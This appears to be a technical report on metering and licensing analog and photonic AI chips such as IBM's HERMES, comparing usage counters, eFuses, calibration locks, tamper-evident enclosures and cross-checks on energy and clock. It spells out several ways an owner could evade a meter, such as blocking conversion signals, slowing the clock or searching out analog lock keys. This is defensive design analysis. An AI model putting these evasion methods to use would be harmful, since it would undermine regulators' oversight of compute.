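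| One hour | 43,800 | One hour |
| One day | 1,800 | One day |

As a rule of thumb, a flash cell survives between a thousand and a hundred thousand rewrites, depending on its type. Copying the counter to the same cell every hour would wear out the weakest type in about six weeks and the strongest in about eleven years. Spreading the copies over many cells could make the chip last longer.

Rounding up, which O'Gara and colleagues also mention, would remove the owner's gain from cutting the power. Each time the chip started, it would add to its count the most work it could have done since the last copy, which is 1.7 trillion MVMs for HERMES with hourly copies. The counter would record a full hour of work if an owner cut the power after 59 minutes, but also if an honest owner's power failed after five. This overcounting is a reason to keep the capacitor for accidental power failures and to make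 the interval between copies short.

Flash has another weakness if the owner can write to it. Petrie warned in 2024 that someone could save a copy of the memory while a licence was fresh and load it back later. Signing the record wouldn't help, because the old record has a genuine signature too. He preferred eFuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but not restore. Many chips already use them to record the oldest firmware they may run, and he guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 spare fuses and a five-year life, a chip could burn one every 18 days, which is enough to count licences but far too few to count conversions.

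Petrie's 2025 design stores no count. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers up, and each licence-checking circuit generates a random 128-bit number that the regulator must include in the next licence. The circuit rejects old licences because they contain earlier numbers. He puts the chance of a new number matching any old one at about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>, even after 36 trillion licences. An owner who cuts the power therefore gains nothing and loses whatever was left of the allowance. Before it can start, the chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers and wait for a reply, which will worry operators who keep their data centres cut off from the internet.

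### Stopping the core

If a chip checked its allowance only when a program finished, an owner could avoid the check by running a program that never finished. Petrie (2024) recommends tying the check to an operation that happens often and is hard to disable. On an analog core, writing the ADC results to their registers is a good candidate.

In Petrie's 2025 design, each of the scattered licence-checking circuits, or "security blocks", controls a small piece of logic that the chip needs. His example is a switch that sends a data packet left or right according to the first bit of its address. When the block's allowance reaches zero, the switch stops working. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the logic they control.

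A block uses fewer than 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them to check signatures. Ten thousand blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion transistors. The regulator's public key is built into the circuit, so the block contains no secret for an attacker to extract.

HERMES has far less room, at 12 by 12 millimetres. A 14-nanometre process fits roughly 30 million transistors into a square millimetre, so one block for each ADC would take up about 15% of the chip. Sixteen blocks per core, or 1,024 in all, would take up about 1%.

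The arrangement of those blocks matters as much as their number. If each one controlled 16 of a core's 256 outputs, an owner who defeated a single block could run a smaller model on those 16 outputs. Every block should therefore control something that all the outputs need. One option is to put a block on each wire of the 24-bit bus, which would take about 1.4% of the chip. An owner who defeated one block would then recover only one bit of every result, which is useless alone. Blocks on the lowest bits would add little protection, though, because HERMES multiplies about as accurately as a digital chip with three- or four-bit weights, so an owner could probably do without several of those bits.

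Microsoft's optical computer would need a different arrangement, because it can run for thousands of passes between readings. A block there could control the electronic switch that closes the loop. Because one switch would give an attacker a single target, a designer might put a separate switch on each variable's path.

Ansari points out that blocks scattered across the chip are exposed, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. One supervising processor in an enclosure is easier to seal, but an attacker then has only one thing to defeat.

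### Large features are easier to edit

One of Petrie's defences depends on small transistors. A focused ion beam can cut and reconnect the wires of a finished chip, but the most common machines, which use gallium, are too coarse to edit features smaller than about seven nanometres. The defence therefore applies to leading AI accelerators but not to HERMES, which is a 14-nanometre chip. O'Gara and colleagues add that ion beams and the electron microscopes used to map a chip are both getting cheaper.

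According to *Attack of the Genes* (Acharya, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2020), analog chips are generally easier to study than digital ones because they have larger features, fewer transistors and fewer external connections. Photonic chips have even larger features, since a silicon waveguide must be a few hundred nanometres wide to confine light.

A designer could put the converters, counter and security blocks on a separate digital chip with fine features and leave only the optics on the coarse one. Lightmatter's processor already has separate control chips in the same package. But the owner might then detach the photonic chip and connect it to converters with no meter. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of similar rebuilding, in which assembly lines converted consumer graphics cards for use in data centres. They suggest that components should compare identifiers and stop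 working if a partner is unfamiliar, but a photonic chip with no logic can't do this.

A sealed enclosure would protect both coarse and fine parts. In one design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip derives an encryption key from the enclosure's electrical properties. Opening the case changes those properties, so the chip derives the wrong key and can't decrypt its own data. The design works even without a battery inside. Heat is a problem for an H100, which draws hundreds of watts, but less of one for HERMES, whose arrays and converters draw about 6.5 watts. A photonic processor with an outside laser would need an opening in the enclosure for the fibre.

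No enclosure will keep out every government laboratory. Ansari argues that an enclosure only has to meet the standard nuclear inspectors use, under which tampering leaves evidence that an inspector will find.

### Withholding the calibration data

An owner who moved a photonic chip to new converters would also need its calibration data, because analog parts vary in manufacturing. The chip could therefore enforce a licence in another way, by keeping this data encrypted and loading it only when a valid licence arrives.

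On a chip like HERMES, the data might include ADC settings and correction constants. Each ADC has registers that adjust its gain and straighten its response, and a small DAC that corrects an offset in its read voltage. IBM's researchers set these once, and the chip stores the settings. The digital unit then uses a gain and an offset constant for each ADC to remove the remaining errors from every result. If each constant takes 16 bits, the constants for all 16,384 ADCs fill 64 kilobytes.

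O'Gara and colleagues suggest responding to tampering by deleting the calibration constants for a chip's input and output circuits. This is one of the milder responses on their list, which also includes burning the chip from above with a layer of nanothermite. After a false alarm, the manufacturer could recalibrate the chip.

The idea has a serious weakness as a lock for everyday licensing because HERMES's settings hardly change. Le Gallo and colleagues found no need to recalibrate for a new network. An owner who copied the settings during the first licence could use them for years, but would have to copy them separately for each chip, since each has its own.

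The owner might be able to work out an ADC's corrections without copying them. Suppose the ADC reads 5 when the true sum is 0 and 115 when it is 100. Its gain is then 1.1 and its offset 5, so any computer can correct later readings by subtracting 5 and dividing by 1.1. Real converters also have curved responses, so the owner would need more than two test points, but measuring them is ordinary laboratory work.

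Photonic cores like Lightmatter's would resist tampering better because they need constant correction for temperature, so settings copied one day could be wrong the next. If the control loop ran only with a valid licence, the core would drift out of adjustment once the licence expired.

### Published locks for analog circuits

Researchers have been designing locks for analog chips since at least 2014, mostly to stop factories from selling extra copies. Tlili, Sayed and colleagues, in *Anti-Piracy of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits in FD-SOI*, sort the earlier designs into three kinds:

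- **Biasing locks** hide the voltages or currents that set a circuit's operating point. The right key, a string of bits, selects the right values. *Leveraging Layout-based Effects for Locking Analog ICs* (2022) lists variants that hide the sizes of transistors or the voltages at which they switch on.
- **Mixed-signal locks** scramble the digital circuits that support the analog ones. In Jayasankaran, Sanabria Borbon and colleagues (2018), *Towards Provably-Secure Analog and Mixed-Signal Locking Against Overproduction*, the analog part suffers from manufacturing variations until the correct key arrives. *MixLock* locks the digital section of an ADC, which then performs outside its specification.
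- **Calibration locks** use the chip's own settings as the key. *Locking by Untuning* does this with the 194 configuration bits of an ADC for radio receivers, and Elshamy, Sayed and colleagues, in *Securing Programmable Analog ICs Against Piracy*, with the settings of a whole receiver. Neither needs extra circuitry.

Calibration locks are the closest match to a licence that releases trim settings. *Locking by Untuning* claims protection only as long as the calibration algorithm stays secret, and Tlili and colleagues add that the algorithm must be too complex for an attacker to devise one. HERMES's gain and offset corrections would be too simple to meet that condition.

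Acharya and colleagues showed how quickly other analog locks can be broken. Their attacker has one working, unlocked chip and a description of the locked circuit, which a laboratory can recover by imaging the chip. A program simulates the circuit with a set of random keys and scores each key by the squared difference between the simulated output and the working chip's output. It keeps the best keys, swaps parts between them, flips a few bits and repeats.

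This search broke every test circuit within two minutes. In a harder test, the researchers locked a radio receiver with a 512-bit key and looked only at its final output. Within five minutes, they recovered the 40 bits that controlled one internal circuit, although 40 bits allow about a trillion combinations.

The search works because a nearly correct key gives a nearly correct output, so the program can tell from each guess whether it is getting closer. With a digital signature, it couldn't tell how close a guess was, because a signature with even one wrong bit is invalid. Analog circuits also have to tolerate manufacturing variations, so more than one key may work.

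A valid licence makes an attack easier in one respect, because the owner already has a working chip with its own settings, whereas a pirate has to find one.

Tlili and colleagues tried to defeat this kind of search with a 168-bit key that sets 24 voltages through scrambled converters. With the right key, their simulated ADC had a signal-to-noise ratio of 46 decibels, or noise of about 0.5% of the signal. Wrong keys averaged 17 decibels, or about 15% noise. That much noise would make a radio unusable, but a neural network might still work. IBM's researchers trained the image-recognition network for HERMES with random noise of 10% of the output range, and Meyer and colleagues' photonic chip recognised 91% of handwritten digits despite an average error of about 19%. The comparison is rough because these figures measure noise in different ways.

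Tlili and colleagues locked the transistors that mattered most, which brought the average for wrong keys down to 4 decibels, or about 60% noise. But the best wrong key was only 17 decibels below the correct one, with about 4% noise, so an owner who found such a key might not need the correct one.

### Locking a chip at the factory

The phrase "hardware metering" already has a different meaning in chip security. Alkabani and Koushanfar's *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* uses it to mean counting and controlling how many copies of a design a factory makes. Their method adds dummy states to the logic that controls a chip's sequence of operations, and their example adds 27 to a design with five real states. Tiny manufacturing differences determine which dummy state a chip starts in, and only the designer, who has the map of the states, can work out the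 inputs that lead back to the real ones. The designer can also add "black hole" states that allow the chip to be disabled remotely.

This kind of lock could be added to an analog core's control logic, for example to the state machines in HERMES that write the weights and manage the links between cores. But a chip powers up in much the same state every time, so the same key should keep working. The method therefore suits one-time activation, and a licence that expires needs something that changes, such as Petrie's random numbers.

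### What happened to older meters

Owners of other metered equipment have been trying to cheat the meters for much longer. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, studied several such systems, and Petrie cites his textbook *Security Engineering* on tamper resistance.

A tachograph records a lorry driver's speed and working hours. Anderson found that about 70% of British tachograph convictions involved no tampering. Typically, two drivers on a long route met halfway and swapped lorries, so neither lorry's chart showed either driver's full hours. About 20% involved interference with the tachograph's power, cables or seals, and only a small remainder involved the instrument itself. Convictions only cover the offences that inspectors caught, so clever tampering may be undercounted. Still, the pattern suggests that a regulator should worry about how chip owners arrange their workloads before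 worrying about physical attacks on the meter, such as those using ion beams.

Prepaid electricity meters, which Anderson helped to develop in South Africa, supply power until a customer's credit runs out. One make reset itself to the maximum credit when the mains voltage sagged, and people who discovered this threw chains over power lines to cause sags. The designers had never tested the meter at low voltage because the specification didn't require it. A chip's usage counter will also have to withstand every kind of power supply fault, including those caused deliberately.

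A postage meter keeps two registers, one for the remaining credit and one for all the postage it has ever printed. Together they should equal the total postage the customer has bought. Someone who has bought £500 of postage and printed £320 should have £180 left. A chip could do the same sum, since its lifetime count plus its remaining allowance should equal the total of all the licences the regulator has issued to it, less any allowance lost in restarts. This simple check would reveal at the next renewal if someone had altered only one register.

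### Intel On Demand

Intel has almost entirely abandoned On Demand, the closest commercial product to a usage licence. On Demand let customers unlock built-in accelerators for a one-off fee or a usage-based charge, starting with the fourth generation of Intel's Xeon server processors.

The technical design followed the principles above. Linux kernel documentation describes an activation file that the processor's hardware authenticates and stores in non-volatile memory. Software can read the "meter certificate", which contains the usage figures, but can't write to it. Box (2022), in *platform/x86/intel/sdsi*, added the Linux code that reads the certificate. The Linux kernel's *intel_sdsi.c* shows that the certificate has a 32-bit counter for each bundle of features and a separate field for the counting unit. A 32-bit counter of MVMs on HERMES would fill up in nine seconds, but it would last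 about 280 years if it counted in billions of MVMs.

Outside reports suggest that Intel's pay-as-you-go licensing did badly commercially. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that server customers resented paying again for circuits already inside processors they had bought. According to TechSpot, Intel archived the project's software on 10 November 2025 and removed many of its web pages. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the feature is missing from the newer Xeon 6 chips.

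Intel's customers could do without the extra accelerators and still have a working server. A usage licence for an AI chip would cover the whole chip, so buyers would have a stronger reason to choose a chip that needs no licence, if one were available. A manufacturer is unlikely to take that risk unless its competitors have to as well, or unless the meter lets it sell to customers that export rules would otherwise prevent it from supplying. Petrie's 2024 paper also describes this export incentive.

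## Combining several meters in one licence

If an owner cuts the wire to a chip's conversion counter, meters for clock cycles and energy can still record the chip's use. Petrie therefore recommends that a chip take several readings and compare them, an idea he credits to Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND. He rates redundant meters as medium importance, below firmware checks and protected memory. O'Gara and colleagues add that a regulator with several meters could switch to a different one if the inputs that matter most to AI development changed.

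To compare readings, the regulator must know how many cycles, joules and output bytes normally go with each conversion, and how much those ratios vary when nobody is cheating. IBM's HERMES chip has enough published measurements to work this out for one licence.

### A licence for 10<sup>21</sup> MACs

Suppose a licence allows a HERMES-like chip 10<sup>21</sup> MACs, and the regulator counts each ADC conversion as 256 MACs. The allowance is then 3.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> conversions. The chip has 16,384 ADCs, and in one-phase mode each completes a conversion every 133 nanoseconds, so the licence lasts 367 days of continuous use.

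This assumes that all 64 cores are full and never wait. If every result had to pass through the cores' digital units, an MVM would take at least 640 nanoseconds and the licence would last 4.8 years. The table covers only the analog work and assumes a metered clock of 1 GHz and one model that stays on the chip.

| Reading | One-phase, whole licence | Four-phase, same 367 days | Four-phase, whole licence |
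|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 367 days | 367 days | 3.9 years |
| MACs | 10<sup>21</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Conversions | 3.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 3.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Clock cycles | 3.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 3.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Energy | 57 kWh | 57 kWh | 224 kWh |
| Weight loads (one per core) | 64 | 64 | 64 |

Over the same 367 days, only the conversion count differs between the two modes. The clock, energy and weight-loading meters give the same readings in both, although the one-phase owner does 3.9 times as much work.

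A regulator would probably split this allowance, because a chip with a year's licence could keep running through a pause for up to a year. With Petrie's example licence of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, the allowance would become about 32 licences of 11.6 days each. O'Gara and colleagues note that smaller licences also have drawbacks, since owners must renew them more often.

### What normal readings look like

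Le Gallo and colleagues published the time and energy that HERMES needs for three kinds of work. The ratios below are those figures divided by the number of conversions. The last column assumes that each core sends on only the results the model uses, at one byte each.

| Work on HERMES | Read mode | Conversions per core per 1,000 cycles | Energy per conversion | Output bytes per conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
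| Bare MVMs | One-phase | 1,925 | 52 pJ | Up to 1 |
| Bare MVMs | Four-phase | 492 | 206 pJ | Up to 1 |
| Deep ResNet-9 layer | One-phase | 226 | 474 pJ | 0.88 |
| Deep ResNet-9 layer | Four-phase | 169 | 737 pJ | 0.88 |
| Image-captioning step | One-phase | 245 | 422 pJ | 0.98 |
| Image-captioning step | Four-phase | 179 | 640 pJ | 0.98 |

Across the four network rows, conversions per cycle vary by a factor of about 1.5 and energy per conversion by a factor of about 1.7. The rows cover only two networks, which is too few to show how much these ratios would vary across other networks.

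Idle time complicates the comparison because an idle chip's clock keeps running and the chip keeps drawing power without converting anything. An honest owner's conversions per cycle can therefore fall to nearly zero, and the energy per conversion can rise without limit. The hardware does set some limits. A HERMES core can't exceed 1,925 conversions per 1,000 cycles or send out more than one byte of results per conversion.

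### Four owners

An honest user might run a model that fits the cores badly, with layers like the first one in ResNet-9, which needs only 56 of a core's 256 outputs. Each MVM still takes the usual time and uses all 256 ADCs, so conversions per cycle stay the same. In one-phase mode, energy per conversion falls by less than 3%, because empty cells save little energy. Output bytes per conversion fall to 0.22. A regulator who set a minimum for this ratio based on well-filled cores would constantly flag this user, so the ratio should have only a maximum. The regulator cannot tell from any of the ratios that the user is getting 2.3% of the computation the licence charges for.

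Another owner lowers precision by switching from four-phase to one-phase mode. In the two networks, conversions per cycle rise by 34% to 37%, energy per conversion falls by about a third, and output bytes per conversion don't change. The fall in energy is larger than the 12% to 15% difference between the networks in the same mode, so it would probably show in the readings. But the owner has done nothing wrong, and a conversion licence charges the same in either mode.

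Lower precision matters more on a core that slices its numbers, such as ISAAC, where switching from eight-bit to four-bit numbers quadruples the MACs per reading. Conversions per cycle and energy per conversion stay the same, and output bytes per conversion only double, from 0.03 to 0.06. A badly fitting layer changes that ratio more than twofold on HERMES. The regulator could avoid the need to detect the switch by licensing one-bit multiplications instead of MACs.

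The third owner slows the metered clock to a tenth of its speed and leaves the data clock alone. Energy and output bytes per conversion don't change, because they don't depend on the metered clock. On the one-phase captioning network, conversions per 1,000 cycles rise from 245 to 2,450, which is above the physical maximum of 1,925. In four-phase mode they rise from 179 to 1,790, just under the maximum, so a regulator who relied on that limit would miss the slowdown.

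If every result had to pass through the digital units, the maximum would drop to 400 and the tenfold slowdown would be obvious. Energy per cycle would also reveal it. The four-phase captioning network draws about 3.7 watts, but with the slowed clock it would appear to draw 37 watts, nearly six times what the arrays and converters draw at full load. A twofold slowdown of the same network could pass both checks. An independent oscillator on the chip would be a better defence, since even a crude one limits the gain from slowing the clock to about 50%.

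The fourth owner blocks nine out of ten "conversion finished" signals. On the four-phase captioning network, conversions per 1,000 cycles fall from 179 to 18, as they would on a chip idle 90% of the time. Energy per conversion rises tenfold to 6,400 picojoules, which idle time could also explain. But output bytes per conversion rise from 0.98 to 9.8, which is impossible on a chip whose meters haven't been tampered with.

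This check is less effective when the model leaves some outputs unused. The owner of the deep ResNet-9 layer could block one signal in eight before the ratio reached 1, and so get 14% more work from the licence. With only 56 outputs in use, an owner could block 78% of the signals, but a licence that charged 43 times too much would still charge about nine times too much.

If the owner also blocked the same share of the byte counter's signals, the ratio would look normal again, and the regulator would have to rely on energy measurements.

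### Checking a count against energy

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how well energy can confirm a declared amount of work on Nvidia's A100, a digital chip. An operator can run the declared work as cheaply as possible, while an auditor has to allow for the most expensive way of doing it. The energy left over can power hidden work, up to a limit of:

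H = ((r<sub>max</sub> − r<sub>min</sub>) × N + ΔE) / r<sub>hidden</sub>

where H is the number of hidden operations, N is the number of declared ones, r<sub>max</sub> and r<sub>min</sub> are the most and least energy a declared operation can take, r<sub>hidden</sub> is the energy of the cheapest hidden operation, and ΔE is the uncertainty about the chip's background energy use. The chip's spare capacity sets a separate limit.

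On the A100, energy per operation ranged from 0.79 picojoules for 8-bit multiplications by zero to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit multiplications, a 25-fold difference. Most of the difference came from the number format. Even if the auditor could confirm the format, the worst case allowed hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared format. Hidden work can exceed that capacity because it can use a faster format.

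In a real attack where declared work took up about 22% of the chip's capacity, the researchers hid another 41% without using more energy than an honest run.

Kimpson and colleagues calculate that the limit on hidden work falls to 0.34 of capacity if the auditor can re-run the declared work and observe the clock speed. Without the clock speed, it stays at about 1. Assuming that the hidden work consists of realistic language-model operations, not multiplications by zero, lowers the limit to 0.071, and a tighter estimate of background power lowers it to 0.059. These figures assume, among other things, that the auditor's hardware closely matches the operator's.

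The same formula works for HERMES if N counts conversions and the background energy is known exactly. A regulator who accepted any value from 422 to 737 picojoules would let the owner of the one-phase captioning network hide 75 conversions for every 100 recorded. If the chip also reported its read mode, the one-phase range would run from 422 to 474 picojoules and the owner could hide only 12 for every 100. Both results rely on the two published networks, so the true ranges are probably wider.

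### Tests of other checks

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study gave a false-positive rate for detecting AI training from power use. Kimpson (2026) has since measured one in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He clamped a current probe to the supply cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while a small language model did its declared work, which included reading prompts, generating text and idling. An anomaly detector fitted only to those recordings flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

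The result depended on the reference recordings. In a smaller check, the detector flagged 29% of the text generation on other days when its reference came from a single session. An operator who slipped training into the recordings could do more harm. Kimpson set the alarm threshold to flag 5% of the calibration windows. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 calibration windows raised the threshold so far that the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training, with no extra false alarms to reveal the problem. For a HERMES-like chip, the regulator or manufacturer should therefore run the calibration over several days, then deliberately block some signals to confirm that the checks respond.

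Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, combined nine built-in readings, including power, clock speed and memory use, on nine Nvidia chip models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. The method also assumes that the owner can't alter the readings, but a licence meter has to guard against such tampering.

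Another option is to compare a chip's counters with those from a trusted run. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) did this on two Nvidia GPUs to detect outsiders corrupting a program. Scheduling, input size and other programs also change the counts and cause false positives, so the method checks each program in short segments. In controlled tests it detected up to 100% of attacks, with a false positive rate as low as zero. A proposed version with checks built into the chip slows programs by 4.6% on average. Because the method needs a known reference, it would suit an owner who runs a few approved models.

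All four tests used digital chips. There appears to be no published test of this kind on an analog or photonic chip. The HERMES ratios above come from dividing published averages, and there is no data on how they vary from hour to hour or from chip to chip.

### What to do about a mismatch

Petrie would cancel the rest of the licence after a failed check. Without a penalty, an owner could keep trying methods of tampering until one worked.

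The penalty is reasonable only if false alarms are very rare. If a chip with an 11.6-day licence raised false alarms as often as Kimpson's detector did, it would lose its licence after about nine hours on average, and the owner could use only 3% of the licensed time. To keep the average loss below 1%, a chip could have no more than one false alarm about every 19 months. A cluster of 10,000 chips would still have about 17 false alarms a day, and each could stop a training job that needed every chip.

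Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and does not by itself prove a violation. A chip could follow the same principle by responding according to how strong the evidence is:

- If a reading is unusual but possible, such as high energy per conversion, the chip records it in a signed log and keeps running. The regulator reviews the log before issuing another licence.
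- If a reading is physically impossible, such as two output bytes per conversion, the chip repeats the measurement. If the result persists, it cancels the rest of the licence.

Repeating the measurement filters out brief glitches. Kimpson's monitor, for example, raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows looked wrong. An honest owner would still lose the licence if a counter broke, so the regulator would need a quick way to inspect the chip and replace the allowance.

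Petrie also suggests storing several licences on a chip to avoid interruptions. This would spare an honest owner downtime after a false alarm, but a cheating owner could also switch to the next licence. Cancelling every stored licence would prevent this but make false alarms much more disruptive.

### How the four proxies compare

The ratings below are judgements based on the designs and measurements discussed so far.

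| Proxy | Tracks the work | Ease of gaming | Ease of tampering | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversions | Well on HERMES, where a full core always does 256 MACs per reading; badly on cores that multiply many times before reading | Hard if the licence charges the design maximum; easy on sliced cores if it assumes a typical rate | Moderate: the owner can cut a side wire, but not a signal that the results also need | High for small layers and sparse models, which pay for unused cells |
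| Weight loads | Badly, because one load can serve for a second or a month | Easy: keep one model in place or use large batches | Moderate: the same write command can drive the counter and the load | Low for a fixed model; high for owners who often change or recalibrate models |
| Clock cycles | Loosely: two owners of the same photonic chip could differ 216-fold | Easy: keep the chip busy and use every wavelength | Easy if the clock comes from the circuit board; harder with an independent oscillator on the chip | High for occasional users, because idle cycles count |
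| Energy | Within a factor of two on the HERMES networks; badly where lasers or heaters dominate | Moderate: lower the precision, cool the chip or move the laser outside | Easy with a sensor on the board, where one added resistor can halve the reading | Moderate: owners pay for standby power and for empty cells |

Conversions are the best meter for HERMES, and output bytes are the most useful check on them. An independent oscillator is the best check on the clock. Energy measurements can reveal only large discrepancies, and the weight-loading count adds little to the cross-checks.

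### Licensing time or licensing work

A regulator who only wants smuggled chips to stop working can license clock cycles and leave out most of the combined scheme. Clock cycles are counted the same way on HERMES, on a photonic core and on a digital chip, and the regulator does not have to decide how many MACs a reading represents. The regulator also has fewer meters to protect from tampering, fewer false alarms to investigate and fewer disputes about empty cells. Even Microsoft's optical computer would be no harder to license than HERMES, provided its meter had its own clock.

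A time licence limits how much computation a chip can do, because no chip can exceed its peak speed, but the limit can be far above the work done. The four-phase captioning step on HERMES does about 1,420 MACs per cycle, less than 5% of the chip's peak of 31,536. A regulator who assumed peak speed for the whole licensed time would overestimate this work more than 20-fold, whereas a conversion count would overestimate it by about 3%.

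That difference matters for rules about training. A US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At two operations per MAC, that is 50,000 licences of 10<sup>21</sup> MACs. A regulator enforcing such a threshold would have to add up the licences of every chip a developer used, including chips rented from several companies. Rahman and Tajdari describe how a developer could stay under a reporting threshold by splitting a training run among cloud providers, and no meter on a single chip can detect this.

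A licence could set both a time limit and a conversion limit, and expire when either is reached. An 11.6-day licence for a fully loaded HERMES in one-phase mode would cover about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> conversions. A regulator could give a customer with modest needs the same 11.6 days but a tenth as many conversions. The regulator could then pause the chip within a fortnight and cap how much work it does.

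The conversion limit would still need an approved rate for each design, and the number of designs is growing. O'Gara and colleagues note that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have started designing their own chips. A regulator might reasonably license time on every chip from the start and add a work limit only for designs whose rates engineers have measured.
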